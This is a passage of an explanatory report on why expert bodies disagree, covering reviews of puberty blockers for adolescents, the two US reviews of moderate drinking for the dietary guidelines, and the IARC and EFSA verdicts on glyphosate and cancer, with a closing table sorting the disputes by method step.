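Withholding puberty blockers also has consequences. A birth-registered male who waits until 18 will probably have a deeper voice, facial hair and a larger frame, and may need surgery or years of hair removal to reduce features that blockers could have prevented. One study in the York review found that birth-registered females who took blockers early in puberty later needed fewer and less burdensome mastectomies. Birth-registered males who started early, however, needed more invasive genital surgery. Puberty continues while researchers collect evidence, so a trial that reports in ten years will come too late to help someone who is 13 today.

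Low certainty also doesn't mean that a treatment fails. The hormone studies that the York team considered good enough to use mostly found better mental health. If a patient has had a thorough assessment, understands the uncertainty and has felt the same way for years, a doctor may reasonably judge that treatment offers the better chance. Helfand, though critical of WPATH, thinks consensus-based guidelines can be justified when good evidence is missing and patients in need are willing to accept more risk, but objects to describing such guidelines as evidence-based.

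Trials of puberty blockers are unusually difficult to run. Researchers could give some adolescents a placebo, but within months the participants would know from their own bodies which group they were in. Those given the placebo might drop out or look for the drug elsewhere, which would bias the comparison. Effects on fertility and adult bone health would take many years to appear. A shorter trial could compare starting now with starting a year later, but it would mainly measure effects over that year.

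The alternatives to medical treatment are not well tested either. Johan Bester, a bioethicist who broadly supported the US government's critical review of these treatments, noted that it found no compelling evidence that psychotherapy treats gender dysphoria itself, although psychotherapy generally helps with distress and carries little risk. If regulators required strong evidence for every option, they would have nothing to recommend. If doctors may provide medical treatment only within research, patients who live where no study is recruiting cannot get it.

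The two sides disagree most about what should happen by default. People who see puberty as the normal course of events want proof before a doctor interrupts it, while those who see an unwanted puberty as a harm in itself want proof before a doctor allows it to continue. Better research could show how much treatment improves mental health, but it would not settle which default is right.

### The US government's review

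In May 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published its own report, strongly critical of medical treatment for minors. In its review of existing systematic reviews, HHS (2025) rated the York and McMaster reviews at low risk of bias, while Noone and colleagues had concluded the opposite about York. Each appraisal supports its authors' position on treatment, so it would be unwise to accept either without examining the reasons.

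All but one of the report's authors were anonymous at first. HHS's *Supplement to Treatment for Pediatric Gender Dysphoria* (November 2025) named nine contributors, including doctors, a philosopher and a specialist in research methods. Five had been paid for legal consulting, expert testimony or speaking related to the subject. Clinicians who write guidelines supporting treatment may also have competing interests, because they often provide that treatment.

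HHS invited three societies that had criticised the report to review it. The Endocrine Society declined, as did the American Academy of Pediatrics, which had condemned the report within hours of its release. The American Psychiatric Association accepted, and replied that the report did not explain clearly how studies were selected and judged. It also said the report ignored possible harms of withholding treatment, including depression and suicidal thoughts.

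HHS relied heavily on the Cass Review but, according to the Association, left out its conclusion that transition would be the best outcome for some young people. The Association also noted that experts had criticised the review's methods, citing Noone and colleagues. These objections are compatible, but they show how both sides can select from the same document. The Cass Review supports much more caution than the US societies do, but it does not support the view that no adolescent should ever have treatment.

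The American societies were still under pressure in October 2026, when HHS demanded answers from medical organisations about their support for these treatments (Walker, 2026, *HHS Demands Answers From Medical Orgs Over Support for Youth Gender-Affirming Care*). Such pressure makes a society's public statements a less reliable guide to what its experts think, whether the society keeps or changes its position.

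| Body | Latest position |
| --- | --- |
| American Academy of Pediatrics | Reaffirmed its support for access in 2023 while ordering a systematic review; condemned the HHS report in 2025 |
| Endocrine Society | Supports treatment for adolescents who meet the criteria in its 2017 guideline; criticised the HHS report and declined to review it in 2025 |
| American Psychiatric Association | Rejected the HHS report's methods in 2025 and pointed to possible harms of withholding treatment |
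| NHS England | No routine puberty blockers since 2024; new reviews of hormones for under-18s in 2026 |

The argument has also reached the New England Journal of Medicine, which published opposing opinion pieces in November 2026, as Vaca (2026) reports in *NEJM, the 'World's Most Prestigious Medical Journal'*. Daphna Stroumsa and Kellan Baker supported treatment. The opposing article backed the HHS report, according to Douglas (2026) in *World's Most Prestigious Medical Journal Publishes Anti-Trans Pseudoscience For The First Time*. Vaca and Douglas both objected to the journal giving the opposing side a platform.

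Some of the missing evidence may already exist in patients' records. Cass asked the York team to trace what happened to former patients of England's youth gender service after they moved to adult clinics. Six of the seven NHS adult clinics did not cooperate, according to The Irish Times' *Thousands of children unsure of gender identity 'let down by NHS'* (2024). The study would have lacked an untreated comparison group, but it could have shown how many patients continued treatment, how many stopped, and how they were doing as adults.

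## Two reviews of moderate drinking for the US dietary guidelines

Two expert panels reviewed the effects of moderate drinking for the 2025–2030 *Dietary Guidelines for Americans*. In December 2024, a National Academies panel concluded that moderate drinkers had a lower death rate than people who had never drunk alcohol. A month later, a panel working for a federal committee on underage drinking reported that the risk of dying from alcohol begins at low levels of drinking. Both panels relied mainly on observational studies.

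A standard American drink contains 14 grams of alcohol, about the amount in a 12-ounce beer or a 5-ounce glass of wine. The Academies defined moderate drinking as up to two drinks a day for men and one for women, the limits in the previous guidelines.

### Why there were two

The federal committee approved its study in 2022 and chose six outside scientists to carry it out. They published their draft as *Scientific Findings of the Alcohol Intake & Health Study for Public Comment* (Shield, Keyes and colleagues, 2025). Although the committee's name refers to underage drinking, the study covered adults as well as teenagers.

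In 2023 Congress asked the Department of Agriculture to commission an independent review from the National Academies and allocated $1.3 million for it, according to VinePair. Fourteen experts wrote the review, *Review of Evidence on Alcohol and Health* (2025). Congress had given them eight questions, seven of which the guidelines' advisers had last examined in 2010.

The two panels therefore had different instructions. Congress wanted to know how moderate drinking relates to particular outcomes, including death from any cause. The federal committee wanted to know how risk changes with each level of drinking. Lowry (2024), in *New Report Reviews Evidence on Moderate Alcohol Consumption and Health Impacts*, points out that the Academies' report offered no dietary advice.

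### How the Academies pooled the studies

For deaths from all causes, the Academies searched for research published between January 2019 and September 2023, because an earlier review for the guidelines had covered the previous decade. The search produced 17,404 articles, which the reviewers narrowed to 27 studies. Eight of these had usable figures comparing moderate drinkers with people who had never drunk alcohol. The eight studies had 572,421 participants in total, and all adjusted for differences such as age, smoking, exercise and social position.

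The pooled relative risk of death was 0.84 (confidence interval 0.81 to 0.87), so moderate drinkers had a 16% lower risk during follow-up. The Academies rated the certainty of this finding as moderate, although they had concerns about bias in all eight studies. They used a scale based on the US Preventive Services Task Force's methods rather than GRADE, under which this evidence would normally have started at low certainty. The guidelines' own advisers had reached a similar conclusion in 2020, from a review of 60 studies, but called the evidence "limited".

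The 16% figure mostly applies to light drinkers. Five of the eight studies looked at people who averaged about 0.7 drinks a day, or five a week, and few had data on men who had two drinks a day. When the National Academies compared heavier with lighter drinkers inside the moderate range, the relative risk was 0.96 (0.87 to 1.06), with low certainty, which is no reason to go from one drink a day to two.

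### How the federal panel built a lifetime risk

The federal panel did not pool studies of total deaths. Its methodology document, *Alcohol Intake and Health Methodology for Public Comment*, listed that as one option and modelling each cause of death as the other. The panel chose the model, which worked in four steps:

1. List the conditions that research causally links to alcohol and that have usable data. There were 22 for men and 23 for women, from liver cirrhosis to road injuries.
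2. Find the relative risk for each condition at each level of drinking. The panel found 56 systematic reviews and asked specialists to choose the most accurate estimate for each disease. It worked out injury risks separately, from data on blood alcohol in people who were injured or killed.
3. Estimate how many lifelong abstainers would die of each condition at each age. The panel took US death records and subtracted the deaths it attributed to alcohol. This required knowing how much Americans drink, and surveys account for only about half of the alcohol sold, so the panel scaled the survey figures up to 80% of consumption.
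4. Apply the relative risks to the abstainers' risks and add up the results over a lifetime, allowing for people who would already have died of something else.

In simplified form, the arithmetic for each condition is the same as for the hip-fracture tablet, with abstainers' risk as the baseline. Suppose 50 in every 1,000 abstaining men die of ischaemic stroke, which is caused by a blocked artery, and 10 die of cirrhosis. The panel's relative risks for men at one drink a day are 0.92 for ischaemic stroke and 1.37 for cirrhosis. Among 1,000 men, drinking that much would prevent 50 × 0.08 = 4 stroke deaths and cause 10 × 0.37 = 3.7 cirrhosis deaths, so the two effects would almost cancel out.

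The panel's headline was that the lifetime risk of dying from alcohol reaches 1 in 1,000 at about 7 drinks a week and 1 in 100 at about 8.5. It gave confidence intervals but no certainty ratings. The draft's fuller results look less tidy:

| Drinks a week | Extra deaths per 1,000 men | Extra deaths per 1,000 women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −16.3 (−46.6 to 11.4) | −14.8 (−34.0 to 5.6) |
| 3 | −10.6 (−40.9 to 16.4) | −10.9 (−30.3 to 10.6) |
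| 7 | 1.7 (−28.8 to 29.1) | 0.2 (−19.4 to 21.9) |
| 14 | 39.3 (9.7 to 69.6) | 40.5 (18.5 to 63.3) |

A negative number means fewer deaths than among lifelong abstainers, so at one to three drinks a week the federal panel's best estimate was a benefit, as the Academies' was. The intervals are wide and include zero, and the panel reported no significant net benefit at any age. But it also found no significant increase in total deaths at seven drinks a week. The 1-in-1,000 headline relies on the best estimate, while the denial of any benefit relies on statistical significance. For men, the risk could reach 1 in 1,000 at anywhere from less than one drink a week to 13.5.

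The evidence of harm is much clearer at two drinks a day, which was within the old guidelines' limit for men. At that level, about 40 in 1,000 people would die from alcohol.

Regulators often limit imposed risks to one death per million lifetimes. A 1969 analysis found that people accept risks from voluntary activities about 1,000 times greater than those imposed on them, which gives the threshold of 1 in 1,000. Britain and Australia have used 1 in 100 for alcohol, but the choice matters little, because on the panel's estimates the higher threshold would allow only one or two more drinks a week.

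### Former drinkers

Many older studies compared moderate drinkers with all current non-drinkers, including people who had quit because they were ill. This can make moderate drinking look protective even if it has no effect. Suppose 10% of lifelong abstainers die during a study, and so do 10% of moderate drinkers. If a fifth of the non-drinkers are former drinkers, and 20% of those die, the death rate among all non-drinkers is 12%. Moderate drinkers then appear to have a relative risk of 10 ÷ 12 = 0.83, close to what the Academies found.

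A German study, *Socioeconomic Status, Alcohol Use, and Mortality*, found higher mortality among abstainers who used to drink. But researchers disagree about how much of the apparent benefit of moderate drinking this explains. Discover's *Even Moderate Drinking Is Not Good for Your Health* describes a reanalysis in which the benefit "all but disappeared" after adjustment for biases in earlier studies. In *Wine consumption, Mediterranean diet, and cardiovascular risk in two Spanish cohorts*, by contrast, people who had between half a drink and three drinks a day had 20% lower mortality than abstainers, and still had 18% lower mortality after former drinkers were removed.

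The treatment of former drinkers probably doesn't explain why the two American panels disagree, because both tried to compare drinkers with lifelong abstainers. The Academies excluded studies that mixed former drinkers with lifelong abstainers. The federal panel made the same choice but warned that some people recorded as abstainers are really former drinkers.

Other biases remain even if the abstainers are genuine. Shield and colleagues note that people who don't drink tend to have other health risks, which researchers struggle to adjust for. Most studies also enrol people decades after they began drinking, so they miss drinkers who died earlier, such as a man killed in a drunken crash at 25. Both problems would make the Academies' 16% too favourable to alcohol, but nobody knows by how much.

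Genetic studies partly avoid this problem. In *Mendelian randomisation*, researchers compare people whose inherited genes make them more or less likely to drink. Since nobody chooses their genes, differences in income or lifestyle should distort the results less. According to Shield and colleagues, such studies find no protection against heart disease, ischaemic stroke or diabetes at low levels of drinking. The panel left them out of its model and used observational estimates, some of which showed protection. If the genetic studies are right, the negative numbers in the table are too low. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reports that a 2026 review in *Addiction*, which included genetic studies, concluded that alcohol's harms outweigh any potential benefits.

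### Which deaths to count

The Academies used death from any cause as their outcome. This captures every effect of alcohol on mortality, including ones nobody has identified, and doesn't depend on doctors recording the cause of death correctly. But it also counts deaths that have nothing to do with drinking. The Academies worried that these could dilute a real effect. The federal panel worried more that they introduce confounding. If moderate drinkers are wealthier and die less often from unrelated diseases, a study of total deaths may make alcohol look protective.

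The final version of the federal study, quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Alcohol Use In The United States*, also says that the people in such studies often don't represent Americans in general. The draft says that people in the studies are more likely than other Americans to die of heart disease and less likely to die of cirrhosis. This difference can reverse a result like the one in the example above, where one drink a day slightly reduced deaths. If only 30 in 1,000 abstainers died of stroke and 20 died of cirrhosis, the same relative risks would mean 2.4 fewer stroke deaths and 7.4 more cirrhosis deaths per 1,000 people who had one drink a day, a net increase of 5.

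Modelling therefore fits the results to the American population better, but it doesn't remove confounding, because most of the relative risks in the model come from the same kind of observational study that the panel criticised. As with the US and Canadian models of breast screening, the result also depends on what the modellers include. The panel left out depression and HIV, for example, because it found no suitable reviews.

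Whether one drink a day looks harmful for women also depends on whether one counts all deaths or only those before age 70. The federal model estimated almost no change in total deaths, because about 5 fewer deaths per 1,000 women after age 70 offset about 5 extra before it. The earlier deaths take away more years of life, so the model estimated about 160 years lost per 1,000 women, although the interval for that estimate also included zero (−29 to 386).

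The two headline figures can't be compared directly. The Academies' "16% lower" refers to the rate of death while researchers were following people. It can't refer to lifetime risk of death, because everybody dies eventually. The federal "1 in 1,000" is the number of deaths caused by alcohol over a lifetime, minus any it prevents. An AI system would be wrong to present the two figures as rival estimates of one quantity.

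### Where the reviews agree

The panels' findings on individual diseases are closer than their headlines:

| Outcome | National Academies, moderate drinking | Federal panel's draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breast cancer | 10% higher (moderate certainty) | Higher, starting with any drinking |
| Ischaemic stroke | 12% lower (low certainty for non-fatal stroke) | 8% lower at one drink a day, 8% higher at two |
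| Mouth cancer | No conclusion | 22% higher at one drink a day |
| Bowel cancer | No conclusion against never drinking | 16% higher in men at one drink a week |

Both panels found that the risk of breast cancer rises with the amount of alcohol a person drinks. The National Academies estimated that each additional 10 to 14 grams of alcohol a day raises the risk by 5%. In the federal model, one drink a day would cause an estimated 19.5 (10.6 to 29.8) cancers of all kinds per 1,000 women over a lifetime, compared with 8.2 per 1,000 men.

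The Academies found too little evidence to say whether moderate drinking affects the risk of mouth cancer. They accepted only studies since 2010 that separated lifelong abstainers from former drinkers, whereas the federal panel drew on reviews of a wider range of studies.

### The dispute over the federal panel

The alcohol industry campaigned against the federal draft. The House oversight committee called the study "fraught with bias" and accused its authors of reaching their conclusions in advance (Ungar and Swenson, 2026, *A government-commissioned study found drinking risks. US guidelines didn't feature its findings*). The Distilled Spirits Council, a trade association, called it "irretrievably flawed". Robert Vincent, the former federal official who led the project, replied that the researchers had passed thorough checks for conflicts of interest and that their findings were sound.

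The critics have a point about the choice of method. One of the six scientists, Jürgen Rehm, had already published an article arguing that pooled studies of total deaths can't answer this question, so the panel's preference for a model was predictable. But his earlier views don't show that any particular relative risk is wrong, and the trade association's members make money from selling alcohol.

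Vincent lost his job in a round of government layoffs in 2025. He told the Associated Press that officials had asked him to "kill the study" and that he had refused. The researchers published the final version themselves in June 2026, in the *Journal of Studies on Alcohol and Drugs*. It kept the draft's main thresholds and, as quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Moderate Alcohol Consumption Associated With Increased Risk Of Mortality And Morbidity*, reported "no protective net effect" at any level of drinking. Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *New Research Links Even Low Alcohol Consumption to Cancer, Heart Disease* describes the lower range more mildly, with "only minimally elevated risks for most conditions" up to seven drinks a week.

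In an editorial published with the study, Vincent wrote that the government had "sidelined" the findings. The health department denied this, telling Ungar and Swenson that officials had reviewed the study alongside the other evidence.

### What the guidelines say

The government published the new guidelines on 7 January 2026. It dropped the limits of two drinks a day for men and one for women and told Americans to "consume less alcohol for better overall health", DiNapoli and Rumney report. It also removed an earlier warning that linked heavier drinking to higher mortality, according to the trade publication Just Drinks. Mehmet Oz, who runs the federal agency for Medicare and Medicaid, summed up the advice as "don't have it for breakfast", The Jerusalem Post reports. He also called alcohol a social lubricant and said that socialising is good for health. Priscilla Martinez-Matyszczyk, who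 co-wrote the federal study, replied that she knew of no research separating the social effect from the health effect.

The American Association for the Study of Liver Diseases (AASLD, 2026) objected to the loss of specific limits. The federal study team agreed that less is better, but wanted the guidelines to advise adults who already drink to have no more than one drink a day. The study's estimates give a man who has two drinks a day a good reason to cut down, but the new wording doesn't tell him whether he already drinks little enough. For a woman who has three drinks a week, neither review shows that stopping would lengthen her life, though both suggest it would slightly lower her risk of breast cancer.

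## Whether glyphosate causes cancer, according to the WHO's cancer agency and European regulators

Glyphosate is the world's most widely used weedkiller. Monsanto introduced it as Roundup in the 1970s, and global use has grown about fifteenfold since 1996, when farmers began planting crops engineered to survive it. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the WHO's cancer agency, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". But eight months later the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which reviews pesticides for the European Union, concluded in its paper *Glyphosate* that the chemical is unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans.

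### IARC's categories

Guyton (2017), in *Glyphosate Harmless Tool or Sneaky Poison*, describes the two steps by which an IARC working group reaches a verdict. The group first grades the human and animal studies separately, as sufficient evidence, limited evidence, inadequate evidence or evidence suggesting a lack of carcinogenicity. It also grades the evidence on mechanisms, meaning how the substance might cause cancer, as weak, moderate or strong. It then combines the grades into an overall classification. Tarazona, Court-Marques and colleagues (2017), in *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity*, match IARC's groups with the European Union's categories:

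| IARC group | Meaning | Nearest EU category |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | 1A, known |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic | 1B, presumed |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | 2, suspected |
| 3 | Not classifiable | No classification |
| 4 | Probably not carcinogenic | No classification |

The groups rank substances by how strong the evidence is that they cause cancer, not by how much cancer they cause. A weak carcinogen belongs in Group 1 if the evidence that it causes cancer is excellent.

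IARC graded the evidence that glyphosate causes cancer as limited in humans and sufficient in animals. Kathryn Guyton, an IARC toxicologist, explained in Scientific American's *Widely Used Herbicide Linked to Cancer* that this combination puts a substance in Group 2A. With weaker animal evidence, glyphosate would ordinarily have gone into Group 2B, so the classification depends heavily on experiments with mice and rats.

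### What each body concluded

| Evidence | IARC | EFSA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human studies | Limited evidence of a link with non-Hodgkin lymphoma | Too weak to justify a classification |
| Animal studies | Sufficient evidence | No convincing evidence |
| Mechanisms | Strong evidence of DNA damage and oxidative stress | No relevant DNA damage in mammals |

The two bodies considered the same human studies. Some case-control studies had linked glyphosate with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. Such studies ask people with and without a disease about their past exposure, so they can mislead if patients remember their spraying better than healthy people do. A cohort study of American farmers, which recorded exposure before following the farmers, did not confirm the link. IARC defines "limited" evidence as evidence that makes a causal link credible, but that chance, bias or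 confounding could still explain. The European rules define the term in the same way, but most of EFSA's experts gave the cohort study more weight and thought the evidence did not meet this definition. All but one of the experts from member states agreed that neither human nor animal studies had shown causation (EFSA, 2015).

To assess how glyphosate might cause cancer, IARC combined results from human cells, mammals, fish, other animals and plants, while EFSA relied mainly on mammals. EFSA discounted DNA damage in mice injected with nearly lethal doses, reasoning that dying cells could have caused it. Tarazona and colleagues, who work for EFSA and the German agency that prepared its assessment, add that IARC left out four negative studies in mammals.

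### Unpublished studies and commercial mixtures

Manufacturers have to test a pesticide on animals before they can sell it, and they usually send the results to regulators without publishing them. EFSA read the original reports. IARC uses only publicly available evidence, so it could consider a company's study only if a regulator had described it in enough detail. This rule lets outsiders check IARC's work. One reason to want such checks is that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) concluded that somebody had probably falsified two glyphosate studies from the 1970s.

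The rule left IARC with only five rat studies and two mouse studies, whereas the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which classifies chemicals for the EU, later counted nine and five. IARC knew about most of the others from a review written on behalf of industry, Greim, Saltmiras and colleagues (2015), *Evaluation of carcinogenic potential of the herbicide glyphosate*. But IARC's *Glyphosate*, the full report of its assessment, explains that the review lacked necessary details, such as how the researchers chose doses and how many animals survived.

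Tarazona and colleagues consider the extra studies an important reason for the different verdicts. However, some of the studies that IARC set aside seemed to show an effect. In one from 2009, lymphoma in male mice became more common as the dose rose, affecting 0, 1, 2 and 5 mice in groups of 51. In another, from 2001, lymphoma was more common at the highest dose in both sexes. EFSA rejected the 2001 study because the mice probably had a viral infection, though ECHA accepted it as valid in 2022. Including every study would therefore have given IARC more positive results as well as more negative ones.

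The bodies also defined the substance differently. Farmers spray commercial products that contain other chemicals, such as surfactants, which help the spray stick to leaves and can be more toxic to animals than glyphosate. IARC assessed glyphosate and these products together. EFSA assessed pure glyphosate and left each product for separate assessment. EFSA could not rule out that some products damage DNA, so its conclusion about glyphosate doesn't fully settle whether products such as Roundup cause cancer.

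But this difference cannot explain the disagreement over the animal studies. IARC's *Q&A on Glyphosate* says the agency based its "sufficient" grade on studies of pure glyphosate and found strong evidence that both the pure chemical and the products damage DNA.

### One set of kidney tumours

Reviewers have interpreted the same tumours in a 1983 mouse study differently. Researchers fed male mice glyphosate for two years, at doses of up to 3% of their feed, then checked them for kidney tumours, which are rare in this strain.

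| Daily dose, mg per kg of body weight | 0 | 157 | 814 | 4,841 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mice with a kidney tumour | 1 of 49 | 0 of 49 | 1 of 50 | 3 of 50 |

Even these counts were disputed. Pathologists at first found no tumour in the undosed control group. The EPA asked for a re-examination, and a panel of pathologists identified one in 1986.

To judge whether such a pattern could be due to chance, researchers calculate a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least this extreme if glyphosate had no effect. By convention, they call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05. The answer here depends on the test:

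| Comparison | p-value |
| --- | --- |
| Highest dose against the control group | 0.32 |
| Trend across all four groups, approximate test | 0.034 |
| Trend across all four groups, exact test | 0.065 |
| Trend, also using control mice from earlier studies | 0.008 |

The first row is a *pairwise* test, which leaves out the two middle groups. A *trend* test uses all four groups to check whether tumours become more common as the dose rises. IARC reported the approximate version of the trend test, which is less reliable with only five tumours. *A comprehensive analysis of the animal carcinogenicity data for glyphosate* (Portier, 2020) calculated the exact version and then added *historical controls*, which are untreated mice of the same strain from earlier studies.

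Historical controls matter here because the tumour is so rare. IARC cites a database in which 1 of 725 untreated males had one. At that rate, groups of 50 would average 0.07 tumours, and the highest-dose group had three. But the study's own control group also had one, which would happen in about one group in fifteen at the historical rate. Kidney tumours may have been more common in this laboratory's mice than in the database, or the pathologists may have looked harder for them.

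IARC concluded that glyphosate could have caused the increase. EFSA objected that the pairwise test was not significant and that the increase appeared only at a dose nearly five times the recommended maximum for such studies. Very high doses can kill cells, and the regrowth of tissue can then lead to tumours that a lower dose would not cause.

The objection about dose is reasonable, but the one about the pairwise test is weaker. With one tumour in the control group, the highest-dose group would have needed seven to reach significance, which is 14% of the mice and about 100 times the historical rate. *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent* (Chartres, Sass and colleagues, 2022) points out that under the EPA's own guidelines, a significant result in either kind of test is enough to reject chance as the explanation.

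Historical controls can also make an increase look normal. In a 1997 study, 6 of 50 male mice (12%) had lymphoma at the highest dose, compared with 2 of 50 in the control group. The trend across doses was statistically significant (p = 0.016), but the difference between those two groups was not. Lymphoma rates in seven earlier control groups had ranged from 3.8% to 19.2%, well above the 12% seen at the highest dose. But one of those groups was unusual, and without it the range was only 3.8% to 6%, which made 12% look high. ECHA reported both ranges and, after weighing all the mouse studies, concluded that glyphosate had not caused the lymphomas.

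### Chance findings across many tests

Each rodent study examines many organs in both sexes, so there are many chances for a false alarm. If researchers ran 100 independent tests on a harmless chemical, they could expect about five p-values below 0.05. Crump, Crouch and Zelterman (2020), who analysed ten of the rodent studies, found no strong evidence that glyphosate causes cancer in animals. They think IARC reached a different conclusion mainly because it did not allow for the number of tests.

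Portier reanalysed 13 studies and found 37 significant increases in tumours. To see whether they formed a pattern, Portier combined studies of the same strain and sex in a model:

log-odds of a tumour = background level for each study + slope × dose

The combined analysis gives each study its own background tumour level but fits one slope to all of them. A positive slope means tumours become more common as the dose increases. For kidney tumours in five studies of male mice, the p-value for the slope was below 0.001. Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a consistent result, although three of the five studies included doses above 4,000 mg per kg. The result remained significant when Portier removed the highest dose, 7,470 mg per kg, but the analysis still included the other two very high doses. For lymphoma in males, the combined result was not significant (p = 0.093), and results varied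 between studies.

Both sides had a stake in these analyses. Portier developed some of his as expert opinions for lawsuits over Roundup, according to a disclosure quoted by GMWatch, a campaign group. Tarazona and colleagues were defending an assessment they had worked on.

### Whether hazard and risk explain the conflict

A *hazard* is something that can cause harm at some dose. *Risk* is the probability of harm at the doses people encounter. If glyphosate causes tumours in mice when it makes up 3% of their feed, it is a hazard to mice, but a person who eats traces of it in bread may face almost no risk.

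IARC and EFSA both drew conclusions about whether glyphosate is a carcinogenic hazard. A common explanation of their conflict, reported by Lincoln Daily News in 2015, is that IARC identifies hazards while EFSA assesses risks. But risk assessment begins with a hazard assessment, and EFSA's announcement was explicitly about a hazard. Tarazona and colleagues say that a substance's hazard should be the same in every evaluation. The conflict therefore differs from the one over e-cigarettes, in which Public Health England and the WHO often answered different questions because they used different comparators.

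ECHA is an even clearer counterexample to the hazard-and-risk explanation because it classifies only hazard. In 2017 and again in 2022, its committee decided that glyphosate did not meet the criteria for a carcinogen. The committee noted that its criteria were very similar to IARC's, including the definition of "sufficient" evidence in animals. That definition requires a causal link in two species or, for example, in two independent studies of one species. IARC thought the animal studies met this standard, and ECHA did not. Chartres and colleagues, who include Portier, also reject that explanation and attribute the conflict mostly to how the bodies evaluated the animal evidence.

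The distinction is still somewhat relevant to ECHA's reasoning. The agency discounted tumours partly because they appeared only at doses that had other toxic effects. Someone who defines a hazard as anything that can cause cancer at *some* dose may find this too strict. ECHA could reply that tumours caused by general poisoning are weak evidence about glyphosate itself, since many chemicals might cause them at such doses.

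European regulators are sometimes stricter than IARC. Tarazona and colleagues compared 53 pesticides that both had assessed by 2017 and found equivalent classifications for about half. The EU was stricter on 14 of the others and IARC on 11.

### The joint WHO and FAO panel

The WHO also runs an expert panel on pesticide residues with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. In 2016 the panel concluded that glyphosate did not cause cancer in rats, but the panel "could not exclude the possibility" that very high doses cause cancer in mice. It judged glyphosate unlikely to pose a cancer risk to people through their diet.

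The difference between hazard and risk helps explain why two WHO-linked bodies published verdicts that seem to conflict. Glyphosate could cause cancer at high exposures, as IARC thinks probable, and still be safe at the levels found in food. The joint panel's conclusion also does not settle the risk to farm workers who get the product on their skin for decades. But the two bodies did disagree about the animal evidence, which IARC called sufficient and the panel found far less convincing. "The WHO says glyphosate probably causes cancer" and "the WHO says glyphosate is unlikely to cause cancer" are both misleading unless they name the body and the exposure.

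### The evidence and the courts since 2017

The largest cohort study is more reassuring than the evidence IARC had in 2015. In 2018 Andreotti and colleagues reported on 54,251 American pesticide applicators, most of whom had used glyphosate. Those with the highest exposure had a relative risk of non-Hodgkin lymphoma of 0.87 (confidence interval 0.64 to 1.20) compared with those who had never used it. The interval includes a modest increase in risk. The study also found a possible link with acute myeloid leukaemia, another blood cancer, but the estimate was very uncertain.

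However, in 2025 Panzacchi and colleagues reported more tumours at several sites in rats given glyphosate or one of two commercial products containing it, at doses far below those in the disputed mouse studies. If other laboratories confirm the result, it will be much harder to attribute the tumours to extreme doses.

Two retractions have changed the evidence less than their publicity might suggest. A journal retracted a 2012 rat study by Séralini and colleagues that linked Roundup to tumours, and another journal republished it in 2014. IARC and EFSA both considered the study inadequate, partly because it used only ten rats of each sex per group. In 2025 a journal retracted a widely cited review from 2000 that had declared Roundup safe, amid evidence that Monsanto employees had secretly helped write it. That evidence is a good reason to distrust the review, but it doesn't change the tumour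 counts in the original laboratory reports.

Court cases have made some of those reports public, but they have also produced headlines that are easy to misread, such as AP's *Supreme Court rejects lawsuit alleging weedkiller caused cancer* (2026). John Durnell, a Missouri man with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, had sued Monsanto for failing to warn him about Roundup. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for the company, because federal regulators had found a cancer link unlikely and did not require a warning. *Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability* (Johnson, 2026) explains that the case was about who decides what a pesticide label says, and whether federal law overrides state claims. The court did not decide whether glyphosate causes cancer. Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, still plans to go ahead with a proposed $7.25 billion settlement of many of the remaining claims.

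Scientists at the US National Institutes of Health have begun a new review of the animal studies, including Panzacchi's, and of blood cancers in people. Lunn, Cuomo and colleagues (2026), in *Glyphosate and Glyphosate-Based Herbicides Cancer Hazard Assessment Protocol*, originally planned to grade how strongly each kind of evidence pointed to cancer. They have since dropped the grades and will instead publish journal articles on the research's strengths, limitations and gaps.

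## Where the five disagreements arise

The glyphosate dispute comes closest to a plain contradiction because IARC and EFSA gave opposite answers to nearly the same question. The other four mix disputed facts with differences in what the bodies asked or valued. This table sorts all five disputes by the step that contributes most to the disagreement.

| Main step | Dispute | Other steps involved | Do the bodies contradict each other on a fact? | Evidence that would settle the fact |
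| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question | E-cigarettes | Certainty, recommendation | On one main point: whether vaping leads young people to smoke | Studies that separate the effect of vaping from the habits of teenagers who try it |
| Estimate | Moderate drinking | Question, studies | Yes, if moderate drinkers' lower death rate is an effect of alcohol | A long randomised trial or, failing that, larger genetic studies |
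| Certainty rating | Glyphosate | Question, studies | Yes: whether it is likely to cause cancer | Independent repeats of the low-dose rat experiments; longer follow-up of heavy users |
| Recommendation | Mammography in the forties | Studies, estimate, certainty | On the size of the benefit, not its existence | A trial of starting at 40 against starting at 50, with modern treatment |
| Recommendation | Youth gender medicine | Question, studies, certainty | Barely: most bodies that graded the evidence call it weak | A study with a comparable untreated group, followed into adulthood |

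One way to find the source of a disagreement between two bodies is to imagine them swapping results at a single step. If the US and Canadian panels on breast screening exchanged their trial estimates, they would disagree more, so those estimates can't explain their disagreement. If the two panels on alcohol exchanged methods, most of their conflict would probably disappear.

None of the five disputes arose mainly because the bodies admitted different studies. Glyphosate comes closest to being an exception, because IARC set aside company studies that it couldn't examine in enough detail. But IARC and EFSA also drew opposite conclusions from the same mouse kidney tumours, and they would still disagree about those tumours if they exchanged studies.

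Some of the evidence in the last column will probably never exist. By the Canadian panel's figures, ten years of screening in the forties would cut breast cancer deaths from about 1.8 to 1.5 per 1,000 women. A trial would need about 360,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. Assigning people at random to drink or abstain for decades would be harder still. The glyphosate experiments are the easiest to repeat, because a rat study takes only about two years.

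For mammography and youth gender medicine, the bodies might still give different advice even if the evidence were complete. If a perfect trial showed that screening women in their forties prevents 0.7 deaths per 1,000 women over ten years, the benefit would fall between the Canadian panel's two decision thresholds.

### How often reviews of one question differ

Conflicting reviews are common in medicine. *How can clinicians choose between conflicting and discordant systematic reviews?* tests a 1997 procedure for picking the best review. It cites a count of 24 systematic reviews on vitamin D and fractures, many with conflicting results.

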